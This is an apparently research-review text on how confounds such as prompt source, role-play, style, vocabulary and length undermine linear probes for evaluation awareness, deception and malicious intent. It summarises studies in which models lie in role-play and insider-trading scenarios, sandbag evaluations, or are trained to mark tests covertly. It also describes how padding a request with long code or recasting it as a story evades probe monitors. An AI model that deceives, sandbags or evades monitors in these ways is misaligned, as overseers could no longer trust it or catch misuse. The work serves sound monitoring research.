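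The labels would also need to change. An MMLU question reworded as a casual message may contain no clue that it came from a benchmark, so the researcher needs to know whether the model took each prompt for a test.

### Sixteen matched pairs

A researcher can state the context outright, instead of relying on a prompt's origin, and leave everything else unchanged. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) did this in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, using 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The two prompts match in style, length and topic. The probe's direction is the difference between their last-token activations, averaged over the pairs.

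Heidari and colleagues built such a direction for each of six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They tested it on 100 WildChat messages and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. Many MASK prompts give the model a role and press it to say something false. The AUROC at the best layer exceeded 0.7 for every model. They set a threshold using more WildChat messages, GSM8K, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The threshold affects accuracy but not AUROC.

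This reintroduces the format differences at the testing stage. A role-play scenario, an arithmetic problem and a user's message differ in much more than whether they belong to an evaluation. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets differ in topic, style and length, but argue that surface features are unlikely to dominate the direction because the pairs hold style and content fixed.

Layout can still change a probe's scores even when matched pairs have kept it from influencing the probe's direction. Suppose the pairs give the direction w = (1, 0), and the topic and layout of MASK shift its activations by (0.8, 3) relative to WildChat. The average scores then differ by w·(0.8, 3) = 0.8, even if the model has the same belief about both sets. To remove this difference, w would also have to be perpendicular to the shift that topic and layout cause.

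Such an overlap is plausible, because exam questions and words like "evaluator" often occur together in the text that models learn from. The direction could also partly represent the word "evaluator" itself. Random directions scored close to 0.5 on average, but that follows from symmetry, since reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2. The narrow spread around 0.5 is more informative. It suggests that a typical random direction does not separate the sets, but it does not show whether the probe separates them by evaluation or by topic.

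Results for Nemotron, the largest of the six models, depended on the benchmark. Its last-token activations separated MASK from WildChat only in the earliest layers. When Heidari and colleagues averaged over all tokens, the middle layers separated them too, but with an AUROC of about 0.3, which means the sign that worked for GSM8K and TruthfulQA was wrong for MASK. If the score measured a belief that all three benchmarks are tests, it should have the same sign on all three.

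Heidari and colleagues also tested whether the probe predicted which MASK prompts would lead a model to mention being tested. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 across all models and layers, about as weak as for random directions. However, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no such mention, so there was little to predict. A model can also notice a test without mentioning it. Steering along the probe direction increased these mentions in several models, which is a different kind of evidence from a classification score.

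### Labels for individual prompts

Donnelly and colleagues tried to record which prompts the model itself identified as tests. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the section sign, §, in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, but not to mention the evaluation in its reasoning. The training began with about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that behave this way. Further training removed most of the explicit comments about testing.

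In the resulting labels, this model's apparent judgement depends strongly on the kind of prompt. The model produced the sign for 99.7% of MMLU questions, 14.8% of WildChat messages and 5.0% of HarmBench requests. Across 3,176 prompts, the sign was more common where the original model had written that something looked like a test question (a rank correlation of 0.42), and slightly less common where it had written that a user might be testing its behaviour.

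The sign is an imperfect label because the training examples paired it with benchmark items and its absence with WildChat messages, so the model may partly have learned to mark benchmark formatting. However, when Donnelly and colleagues added a sentence saying that the interaction was not an evaluation, the sign almost disappeared from every dataset they tested this way, including MMLU, where it fell to 0.1%. Telling the model that it was under evaluation raised the rate on HarmBench to 94.3%. The questions themselves did not change, so the model was not responding to their layout alone.

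Because each prompt had a label, Donnelly and colleagues could compare marked and unmarked prompts from the same dataset, so a probe could not succeed by recognising the source. They built the 16-pair direction from the original model and applied it to the trained one just before its reasoning began. The AUROC was 0.48 on WildChat, and 0.49 and 0.44 on two sets designed to study evaluation awareness. All three confidence intervals included 0.5.

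On the fourth set, the reasoning benchmark BBH, the same direction reached an AUROC of 0.93. But every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.97. At the start of the reasoning, the direction's AUROC on BBH fell to 0.43. Using prompts from a single dataset removed the difference in source but left a surface feature that was nearly as informative.

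Developers' system cards typically report how often a model mentions being tested, but Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 also included contrastive prompts for an internal measure. Donnelly and colleagues built a direction from these prompts. Like the other directions built from contrasting prompts, it had a median AUROC between 0.45 and 0.56 across the four datasets and ranked WildChat messages slightly worse than chance. This result is weak evidence about how well Anthropic's measure works on Claude, because the experiment used a different model with extra training.

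The best probe was built from examples of the original model's own reasoning, with and without comments about being tested. Its median AUROC was 0.66, and it reached 0.79 on WildChat, where every message came from the same collection. The WildChat result is stronger evidence than a separation between two datasets. But WildChat includes some exam-like questions, and the probe may detect their form rather than whether the model thinks they are a test.

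## Role-play, style and topic in probes for deception

Language models trained to be honest rarely deceive anyone unprompted, so researchers who need examples of deception usually have to elicit them by telling a model to lie or by giving it the role of a character with something to hide. The deceptive examples may then contain an instruction or a plot that the honest ones lack. This difference is a confound because a probe could detect it instead of deception.

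### Instructed pairs and role-play

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on one dataset of each kind. The first contains pairs of prompts, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to be dishonest, both followed by the same true scientific fact. The probe receives the activations at every token of the fact except the last five, so at the tokens it receives, the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely.

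Both texts in a pair state the same fact and differ only in the instruction, so the probe cannot use the fact's wording to predict the label. But neither text contains a lie. The probe learns whatever effect the instruction has on the activations at later tokens. That effect might include an intention to deceive, or it might be little more than a trace of the word "dishonest" in the instruction.

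The second dataset contains short scenarios in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone. In one, an athlete with a swollen ankle assures his coach that it has healed. These answers do contain lies, but the accompanying stories are about secrets, excuses and fear of discovery.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probes in more realistic settings. In one, Llama plays a trading bot and receives a tip about a company. Its employer's policy forbids trading on the tip, and if Llama does so anyway, its manager asks whether it had inside information. In another, the model deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. On these and similar tests, the AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers.

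Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave the transcripts to GPT-4o, another language model, and asked whether Llama had been deceptive. GPT-4o did about as well as the probe, although the researchers had spent more effort refining the probe. They considered probes promising for monitoring but not yet a robust defence.

They also acknowledged, as Gupta and colleagues note, that their probes may detect topics related to deception. The main probe fired much less on ordinary chat than on honest answers in the deception tests, which suggests it responded partly to topic. The threshold for a 1% false-positive rate was set on chat unrelated to deception, so the rate may be higher on honest answers like those in the tests.

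Suppose a probe's scores average 0 on ordinary chat, 2 on honest answers about insider trading and 4.5 on deceptive ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the chat and 98.5% of the deceptive answers, and the AUROC between honest and deceptive answers is 0.96. All three figures match the published results, but the threshold also flags 37% of the honest answers about insider trading.

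### Honest answers that resemble lies

Gupta and colleagues tested the two probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on honest texts that look deceptive. In some tests, Llama recited lies as an actor's lines, gave sarcastic answers, played a game called "Wrong Answers Only", or spoke as a visiting alien or a medieval peasant. In others, it paraphrased a lie or translated one into Spanish.

Both probes, one trained on role-play and the other on instructed pairs, flagged 87–100% of the sarcastic answers, the wrong answers in the game, the recited lines and a set of counterfactual answers. They flagged fewer than 36% of the alien's answers, the paraphrases and the translations. The role-play probe flagged 96% of the medieval peasant's answers, while the instructed-pairs probe flagged 4%. The role-play probe had the higher rate in every test.

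These tests show that an alarm using these thresholds would go off constantly in some harmless conversations. They contain no real lies, so they can't show whether a lie would have scored even higher.

In the game, the user asked for false answers. The alarms are therefore errors if a probe is meant to detect deceptive intent, but not if it is meant to detect statements the model knows are false. The alarms on recited lines are the clearest errors, because the model is only repeating the user's words. But the prompt also describes the line as a "fabricated excuse", so the probes could have responded either to the line or to that description.

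The low rates for paraphrases and translations are weaker evidence that the probes detected a harmless task. In the printed examples, the model surrounds the lie with remarks such as "Here's a paraphrased version of the response". Gupta and colleagues averaged the probe's score over every token of the answer, so this ordinary helpful prose could have pulled the average below the threshold.

In the printed example for the alien, the persona is asked to complete a sentence about the largest country and correctly names Russia. If many of its answers were true, the low rate for this persona does not show that the probes can tell a character's mistaken belief from a lie.

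The peasant, by contrast, claims that the human eye can see evil spirits. Gupta and colleagues label this false claim honest because it follows from what a peasant would believe. Whether the role-play probe was right or wrong 96% of the time depends on that label.

### Personas with false beliefs

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, use the opposite label. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently asserts as its default assistant persona, even if the character it is playing would believe the statement. By this definition, the peasant's claim about spirits is a lie. They chose this definition because users see the same false content whatever the model's reason for producing it.

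The dataset contains 8,916 answers from three models, using 15 personas that include a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. Each question has a true answer from the default assistant and a false one from a persona. Eight existing probes were then tested, each retrained according to its original method.

In this form, the system prompt reveals the label, because every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true answer follows the default one. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore made a second version, in which they inserted both answers after the same persona prompt. They also built three tests in which the true answer lacks something that usually accompanies truth:

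- **Likelihood.** The prompt shows questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so the model becomes more likely to give a wrong answer next.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character who believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but who may or may not express that belief.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets.

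The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where a high value means the probe scored true answers as more honest than false ones.

| Probe's training data | Different system prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed pairs (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
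| DolusChat, with true and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on instructed pairs lost its advantage once true and false answers had the same system prompt, as expected if it had learned to detect the prompt. Performance hardly changed for the DolusChat probe, whose training data had the same prompt for both kinds of answer.

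However, when the shared prompt assigns the role of a flat-earther, an answer that calls the Earth a globe goes against the prompt, and the model would probably not have written it. A probe that treats obedient or likely answers as honest would therefore also do badly in this version.

The compliance test supports that explanation. Nearly every earlier probe scored below 0.5 on it, so those probes tended to rate the obedient wrong answer as more honest than the disobedient right one. The one exception ranked answers backwards on several other tests.

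Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on simple true and false statements, together with questions accompanied by a system prompt that requires the wrong answer. For these questions, they included both the required answer and the correct one, and labelled each by whether it was true. They note that the probe's perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are unsurprising, because they designed the training data to separate those features from truth.

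The score of 0.976 with a shared persona prompt is more informative, since the training data contained no such personas. The most similar earlier probe, trained without the wrong answers the model was told to give, reached 0.885. The new probe's training data also included a third topic, which may account for part of the gain.

Other confounds probably remain. One of the eight earlier probes reads activations at the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?" On Gemma 4, a newer model from Google, this probe was nearly perfect on all three confounder tests, but its AUROC was 0.171 when both answers had the same persona prompt.

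### Writing style

A persona changes both what a model claims and how it writes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) varied the writing style separately, using four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once with a system prompt asking for honesty and once with a prompt asking for deliberately false answers. Probes trained on the last token of these answers had AUROCs of at least 0.998.

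A text-only baseline scored about 0.55 for the two smaller models and slightly below 0.5 for the larger ones. It cannot have included the system prompts, because they reveal the label and would have raised its score. So the probes were not simply detecting words in the answers, but they could still have detected the effect of the prompt.

Kumar then extended both prompts with a sentence asking for one of eight styles: pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, formal academic, slang, robotic, poetic or sarcastic. The average AUROC across the styles fell to 0.65 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.76 for the 4-billion, 0.61 for the 12-billion and 0.49 for the 27-billion. Kumar's explanation is that larger models follow a style instruction more faithfully, which overwrites the subtle stylistic differences that the probes had learned.

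To test whether more varied training data would help, Kumar retrained probes for two of the models on the plain answers plus the pirate, formal, robotic and poetic ones. On the four styles left out of training, the average AUROC was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

Training on varied styles accounts for only 0.062 of the larger model's rise from 0.485 to 0.983. The second experiment used layer 34 instead of layer 27, and at the new layer a probe trained only on plain answers already averaged 0.921 on the same four styles. The smaller model's plain probe also did better in the second experiment, at 0.916 compared with 0.78, and Kumar does not explain that difference.

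Kumar concludes that the collapse was entirely an artefact of narrow training data. The like-for-like comparison supports a weaker claim, that training on varied styles helps, especially with the hardest cases. It also shows that results on plain answers are a poor guide to choosing a probe. Past the first 30% of the network, every layer had an AUROC above 0.996 on plain answers, but the larger model's probe worked on answers in the style of pirates and poets at one of these layers and failed at another.

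Sarcasm remained the hardest unseen style, with AUROCs of 0.937 and 0.932 after the extra training. An honest sarcastic answer can state the opposite of the truth, so sarcasm also changes the content that the probe is supposed to classify.

### Intended lies and failed ones

The style tests did not control for the instruction to give a false answer, a surface feature that preceded every deceptive example. A probe could therefore learn to ignore style and still detect the instruction rather than deception.

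In Kumar's study, between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive still contained the correct answer, so the models had often failed to lie. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe separated these failed lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.998 for apparently successful lies. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.998 and 1.000.

A probe that detected false statements should have done worse on the failed lies. Kumar thinks the probes more likely detected the deceptive prompt, although a model might intend to lie and then fail to do so.

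A program sorted the answers roughly, checking only whether the expected words appeared. In one case it counted an answer as a successful lie because the model had written "World War II" instead of "WWII". But such errors are unlikely to explain why the probes were almost perfect on both groups.

Uncertainty was another possible confound. When a model invents a false answer, it may have many plausible words to choose from, whereas the true answer is often fixed. The *entropy* of its prediction measures this uncertainty:

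H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Earlier work had found higher entropy when language models lied, so a probe might have been detecting uncertainty.

Kumar estimated entropy at the probe's layer for each model on three deception datasets, which gave 12 comparisons. If the probes were detecting entropy, the rank correlation between their scores and entropy should have been above 0.8. The strongest correlation had an absolute value of 0.454, and the sign varied between models and datasets. Removing the entropy-correlated variation from the activations lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

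That makes entropy a poor explanation for these results, but any other effect of the prompt could still explain them, including the trace of the instruction itself.

### Reversed rankings on new datasets

A probe that detects deception in general should work on lies that another researcher collected differently. Kumar tested this on the instructed falsehoods, role-play conversations, and answers that contradicted the model's estimated beliefs. Each probe did well on the dataset it was trained on. But for the largest model, the probe trained on instructed falsehoods had an AUROC of 0.46 on role-play and 0.147 on the belief-contradicting answers. The role-play probe reached 0.774 on instructed falsehoods but 0.222 on the belief-contradicting answers.

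Retraining each probe at the layer that worked best for the target dataset did not improve the average. Kumar infers that different kinds of deception occupy different regions of the activations, and rejects the idea that deception has a single direction.

Part of the argument for that rejection is weak. Kumar found that the direction in which activations varied most gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, but that direction need not be the one that best separates honest answers from deceptive ones. A full linear probe also uses a single direction, w, and it scored at least 0.998. The failed transfers are better evidence because they show that the direction that works for one dataset fails on another.

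In August 2026, another researcher ran a similar test on the role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging answers that Llama-3.3-70B had produced for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The researcher ran these answers through five smaller Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and trained a separate probe for each combination of model and dataset.

On held-out conversations from the same dataset, the average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across the 30 tests on a different dataset, it was 0.468. Some of those tests scored much lower. When the researcher trained probes on role-play and tested them on sandbagging, the AUROC was between 0.157 and 0.273 for all five models.

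A probe whose direction was unrelated to the new labels would score close to 0.5, so an AUROC of 0.157 points to a strong association with the wrong sign. Chance can't plausibly explain the reversals, since even the smallest was about 14 standard errors below 0.5. Multiplying every score by −1 would raise the AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84.

Correcting the sign is of little use in monitoring, because the operator would need labelled examples from the new setting to know that it was wrong, and could use those examples to train a new probe instead.

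In the two-feature calculation, this kind of reversal occurs when the probe puts most of its weight on a feature that accompanies deception in one dataset and honesty in the other. Suppose liars in the role-play scenarios give more elaborate answers than honest characters do. If the sandbagging model explains its correct answers at length but not its wrong ones, a probe that detects elaborate writing would score the correct answers as more deceptive.

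The researcher suggests that format may have contributed, because the role-play answers are free-form dialogue and the sandbagging answers are multiple choice. But in a linear probe, a format shared by all the sandbagging answers shifts every score by the same amount, which changes how many answers cross a threshold but leaves their ranking and the AUROC unchanged. For the ranking to reverse, some feature must also differ between the honest and deceptive answers within the sandbagging set.

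Probes trained and tested on sandbagging reached AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 in every model, including the one with 1 billion parameters. A model that small probably often doesn't know which answer is correct, so its probe may have relied on some simpler difference between the two groups.

The experiment also provides limited evidence about deception because the small models were reading another model's answers, not deciding whether to deceive anyone. A model can process a lie without recognising it. The experiment did not test the original probe for Llama-3.3-70B, so its reversals do not contradict the high scores that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported. The reversals show that a probe can do well on one of these datasets using features that lead to wrong classifications on another.

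### When the label may be wrong

All these comparisons assume that the researcher knows which answers are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. They are most worried about strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal.

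Strategic deception means misleading someone in order to influence what they believe, as a poker player does by bluffing. A stick insect misleads predators without doing anything. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice reacts to a trigger, probably without trying to influence what Alice believes. The transcript might look the same if the model were trying to fool her. To tell the difference, a researcher has to change the circumstances, such as what Alice already knows, and see whether the model changes its answer.

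Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is being deceptive. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from the honesty benchmark MASK in which a secret service agent hides a security breach from the US president. Gemini wrote a scene that described the agent's posture and voice, which suggests it was writing fiction and did not expect to mislead anyone.

They also asked several models whether such system prompts were likely to appear in real use. All but one rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Being asked may have made the models suspicious, so their answers don't show what they assumed during the role-play.

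The same doubt applies to the insider-trading test. Llama may treat the manager as a person to deceive or as another character in a story. If it treats the manager as a character, a probe that gives the false report a high score has detected a portrayal of deception, and its AUROC on this test would be just as high.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from Alibaba, it kept claiming to be Qwen through ordinary questioning. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. The researchers infer that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity.

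If that is right, "I am Qwen" is a mistake, and a probe that rates it as honest is correct. If Gemini still represents itself internally as Gemini, the statement is a lie that the probe failed to detect. The score cannot show which label is correct, because using it that way would assume that the probe works.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by looking for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent. Von Klinski and colleagues do this by asking the default assistant each question five times and keeping only those it answers correctly. Their labels are much easier to check, but they include the flat-earther who misleads nobody. They also leave out deception that involves no false statement, and Anthropic points out that a model can conceal a great deal this way.

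Another approach is to label examples using the model's written reasoning. If the model writes that it plans to mislead the user, the label is hardly in doubt. But every example labeled deceptive this way explicitly discusses deception, which is a surface feature. Smith and colleagues warn that a detector validated on such examples might miss deception that the model does not write about.

Work in 2026 has begun to distinguish between types of lie. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), Natarajan and colleagues found that different types can have different representations in a model, although some overlap heavily. Another group trained 13 models to lie and checked their written reasoning for evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. Every activation-based detector did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie.

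Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes for the language model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B on four types of lie. The table shows the AUROCs of a logistic regression probe trained on other data, at two model depths. For comparison, Moustafa and colleagues trained a new probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half, using activations from a follow-up question about deception.

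| Type of lie | One-fifth of the way through | Two-thirds of the way through | Probe trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 at both depths |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender, which training had told it to keep secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 at both depths |
| Choosing a wrong answer when the user mentions a harmful purpose | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 and 0.82 |
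| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 and 0.95 |

The last column shows that something in the activations separates the labels within each dataset, though it could be a surface feature. Asking the model an explicit question did not solve the transfer problem either. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues obtained near-perfect separation by asking "Was your last response deceptive?" and probing the activations afterwards, but a similar probe averaged below 0.5 across these four datasets.

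The most consistent reversal, at 0.14 and 0.13, has at least two possible causes. One is that the probe had learned to associate danger with deception. An honest answer to the question about a hazardous task admits to dangerous knowledge, while the lie is an innocent-sounding denial, so such a probe would rank the honest answer as more deceptive.

The labels could also be wrong. Moustafa and colleagues count a denial as a lie if the model has shown the relevant knowledge elsewhere. But Smith and colleagues note that models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes deny abilities they clearly have, and that it is unclear whether the models are aware of these abilities. If such a denial is only a trained reflex, the model has no intention to deceive that a probe could detect, even though its answer is labelled deceptive.

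Wrong labels alone would push the AUROC towards 0.5, not down to 0.14, so the probe must also be responding to some other difference between the denials and the admissions. Correcting for that difference would still not show whether the model knew its denials were false.

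## Vocabulary in probes for harmful intent, truth and emotion

Developers train probes to detect requests from people who want to misuse a model, and a high score can stop the model from answering. Words such as "malware" are far more common in malicious requests than in everyday ones, so the probe may detect vocabulary instead of intent. Probes for truth and emotion have a similar weakness, because true statements tend to pair words that often occur together, such as "Paris" and "France", and emotional passages tend to contain emotion words.

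### Deleting the dangerous words

*The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, reports that the AUROC of probes for malicious intent in several language models fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the words that best predicted the label. The researchers conclude that the probes had relied on surface features rather than on any understanding of the requests.

The fall shows that the probes depended on those words. But an AUROC below 0.10 means the ranking was reversed, as with some deception probes, so the scores still separated the two classes.

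The reversal depends on which prompts lost words. Suppose a probe only counts security terms, and each malicious prompt contains four while each benign prompt contains one. The probe's AUROC is 1.0. If a researcher deletes the terms from only the malicious prompts, those prompts score 0 while the benign ones still score 1, so the AUROC falls to 0. If she deletes the terms from both classes, every prompt scores 0 and the AUROC is 0.5.

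A reversal after deleting words from both classes would need another explanation. Malicious prompts would lose more words than benign ones, and the probe might give low scores to the short or broken sentences that remained. Deleting a word can also remove the intent. "How do I build a bomb?" without its last word gives a human reader little reason for alarm either, but the dataset still labels it malicious.

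*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports smaller drops in performance for probes that detect sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. Filtering out text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered their AUROC by 8 to 38 points.

*The Illusion of Intent* also tests probes on malicious and benign prompts that share their vocabulary. A hypothetical pair would be "How do I stop people reading my colleague's messages?" and "How do I read my colleague's messages without people stopping me?" A probe that counts words would score them nearly the same. Standard probes showed further weaknesses on such pairs. Training on matched pairs improved the results substantially, but so far only in a pilot study.

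### Harmless requests in a malicious format

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on the last-token activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Each training set combined one collection of malicious prompts with one collection of benign ones. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two collections. Classifiers given only counts of words and short word sequences scored between 84% and 100%, so vocabulary alone could predict most of the labels.

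The probes did much worse on new collections. One probe for Llama-3.1-70B, trained on the malicious set ForbiddenQuestions and the benign set Alpaca, detected only 0.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 0.5% of those in HarmBench. A badly placed threshold alone is unlikely to explain these low rates, although it could produce them even if the probe ranked harmful requests above harmless ones. The same probe flagged 5.4% of the harmless requests in Dolly, more than ten times its detection rate for harmful ones.

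Sentence form may have contributed. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench consist largely of commands. A probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca could have learned to classify questions as malicious and commands as harmless.

To separate harm from phrasing, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to replace the dangerous content of malicious prompts but keep their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of these cleaned prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts, the probes flagged only 0–17%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the typical phrasing of malicious prompts.

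The paper is inconsistent about how the cleaned prompts were labeled. According to one passage, a probe that detected harm would do badly on them, which makes sense only if they kept the label "malicious". An accuracy of 8% would then mean that the probe correctly classified 92% of these harmless prompts as benign. The benign label fits the other results better, because under the malicious label those results would mean that the probes flagged nearly all of the harmless paraphrases.

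The cleaned prompts were also odd in ways that could have affected the probes. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose replacements that sounded or looked like the original words, and gave "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. A model might process such a phrase as a disguised harmful request. Wang and colleagues paraphrased only the cleaned prompts. If the probes had also classified paraphrases of the original malicious prompts as harmless, that would suggest they detected phrasing alone.

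More direct evidence that single words trigger false alarms comes from XSTest, whose safe questions use alarming words in harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged 40–80% of these questions. Choosing another layer didn't help with new collections, and replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network didn't help with the cleaned prompts.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models classified at least 96.5% of each of four collections correctly. The researchers infer that the models understand harmfulness but the probes do not use that understanding. However, the prompts came from the original collections, where vocabulary and phrasing also match the labels. Asking the models about the cleaned prompts would have been a fairer comparison.

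Activations can contain information about intent that word counts miss, though the evidence here is for communicative intent (what a speaker wants from the listener), not harmful intent. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) trained a probe on seven pairs of phrasings and tested it on an eighth pair with different words. The probe scored 0.99 on the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, while a word counter scored 0.48, close to chance.

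A word counter is a weak baseline because it can't link a new word to an old one with the same meaning. In a second design, every prompt contained a request and only the request's content differed. The word counter reached 0.69, and the probes for four models scored between 0.90 and 1.00.

### Attacks in long prompts

A probe can fail even when its training data include harmless requests with dangerous vocabulary, as Google found with Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their benign examples included "hard negatives", such as a question about how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Security experts selected and labelled these.

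A simple linear probe flagged 11.4% of new hard negatives and missed 13.7% of short attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the same prompts, flagged 14.1% and missed 8.6%. The probe's false-alarm rate is much lower than the 40–80% that Wang and colleagues found on XSTest, but the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the hard negatives.

The same linear probe missed 99.1% of attacks when the researchers surrounded them with large amounts of computer code. It averages the scores of all n tokens in a prompt:

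score = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the activation vector at token j. Suppose the tokens of a malicious request score 4 on average, ordinary code scores −1, and the threshold is 0. A request of 100 tokens scores 4 by itself. If 900,000 tokens of code accompany it, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone. Length is a nuisance variable that became important when the prompts became longer. It was not a confound in the training data, because the malicious and benign prompts there were both short.

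Another version of the probe kept the same weights but scored each prompt by the highest value of a running average in which each new token counted for half. It missed only 1.7% of the long attacks, so the weights could still detect these attacks, which averaging over the whole prompt had hidden. But a longer prompt gives the running average more chances to exceed the threshold by accident, and the false alarm rate on long harmless prompts rose from 0.5% to 13.6%.

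| Classifier | Hard negatives flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 16.8% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe | 10.1% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
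| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but this alone did not prevent failures on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues fixed them by calculating the weighted average within windows of ten tokens and using the highest average. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The retrained probe missed 1.3% of long attacks.

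Neither repair dealt with attacks written as stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as a narrative containing the harmful request, and an automatic check confirmed that the model's response was still harmful. The ten-token probe missed 42.5% of these prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%, so they were also harder for a full language model to recognise. The probe's extra misses might come from a change in vocabulary, but a story also changes the format and makes the request's purpose less obvious.

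### Truth and negation

Researchers often train truth probes on simple statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany". Levinstein and Herrmann found that one such set of probes, developed by Azaria and Mitchell, failed on negated versions of its training statements (cited in Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*).

One possible cause is that affirmative statements are true exactly when the two names in them belong together, and negation reverses this. "Paris is not in France" is false, although its two names belong together. A probe that detected the association between the names would therefore be right about every affirmative statement and wrong about every negated one.

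In 2024, Bürger and colleagues described the problem using two directions in the activations, one for truth in general and one whose effect depends on *polarity*, or whether the statement is affirmative or negated. In simplified form:

h = t g + t p q + noise

Here t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is the effect of truth in general, and q is the effect that changes sign with polarity. In the Paris example, the product tp is +1 whenever the two names belong together.

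If a researcher trains a probe only on affirmative statements, tp always equals t, so the earlier two-feature calculation applies, with g as the effect of the state and q as the effect of the surface feature. If q is larger than g relative to the noise, the probe classifies most true negated statements as false. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements gives a crossed design, in which tp no longer predicts the label. One of the eight earlier probes that Von Klinski and colleagues tested was trained on both kinds of statement.

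Haller and colleagues trained new probes on negated statements instead of reusing probes trained on affirmative ones. With a non-linear probe, negation did not reduce the AUROC. They conclude that the earlier failure came from the trained probe, not from the model's representation of truth.

This result shows that the activations still separate true from false negated statements. But a probe trained only on negated statements could succeed by learning the reverse rule, that a statement is true when its names don't belong together. A single probe has to work on both affirmative and negated statements to show that the model represents truth independently of polarity.

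### Reworded statements

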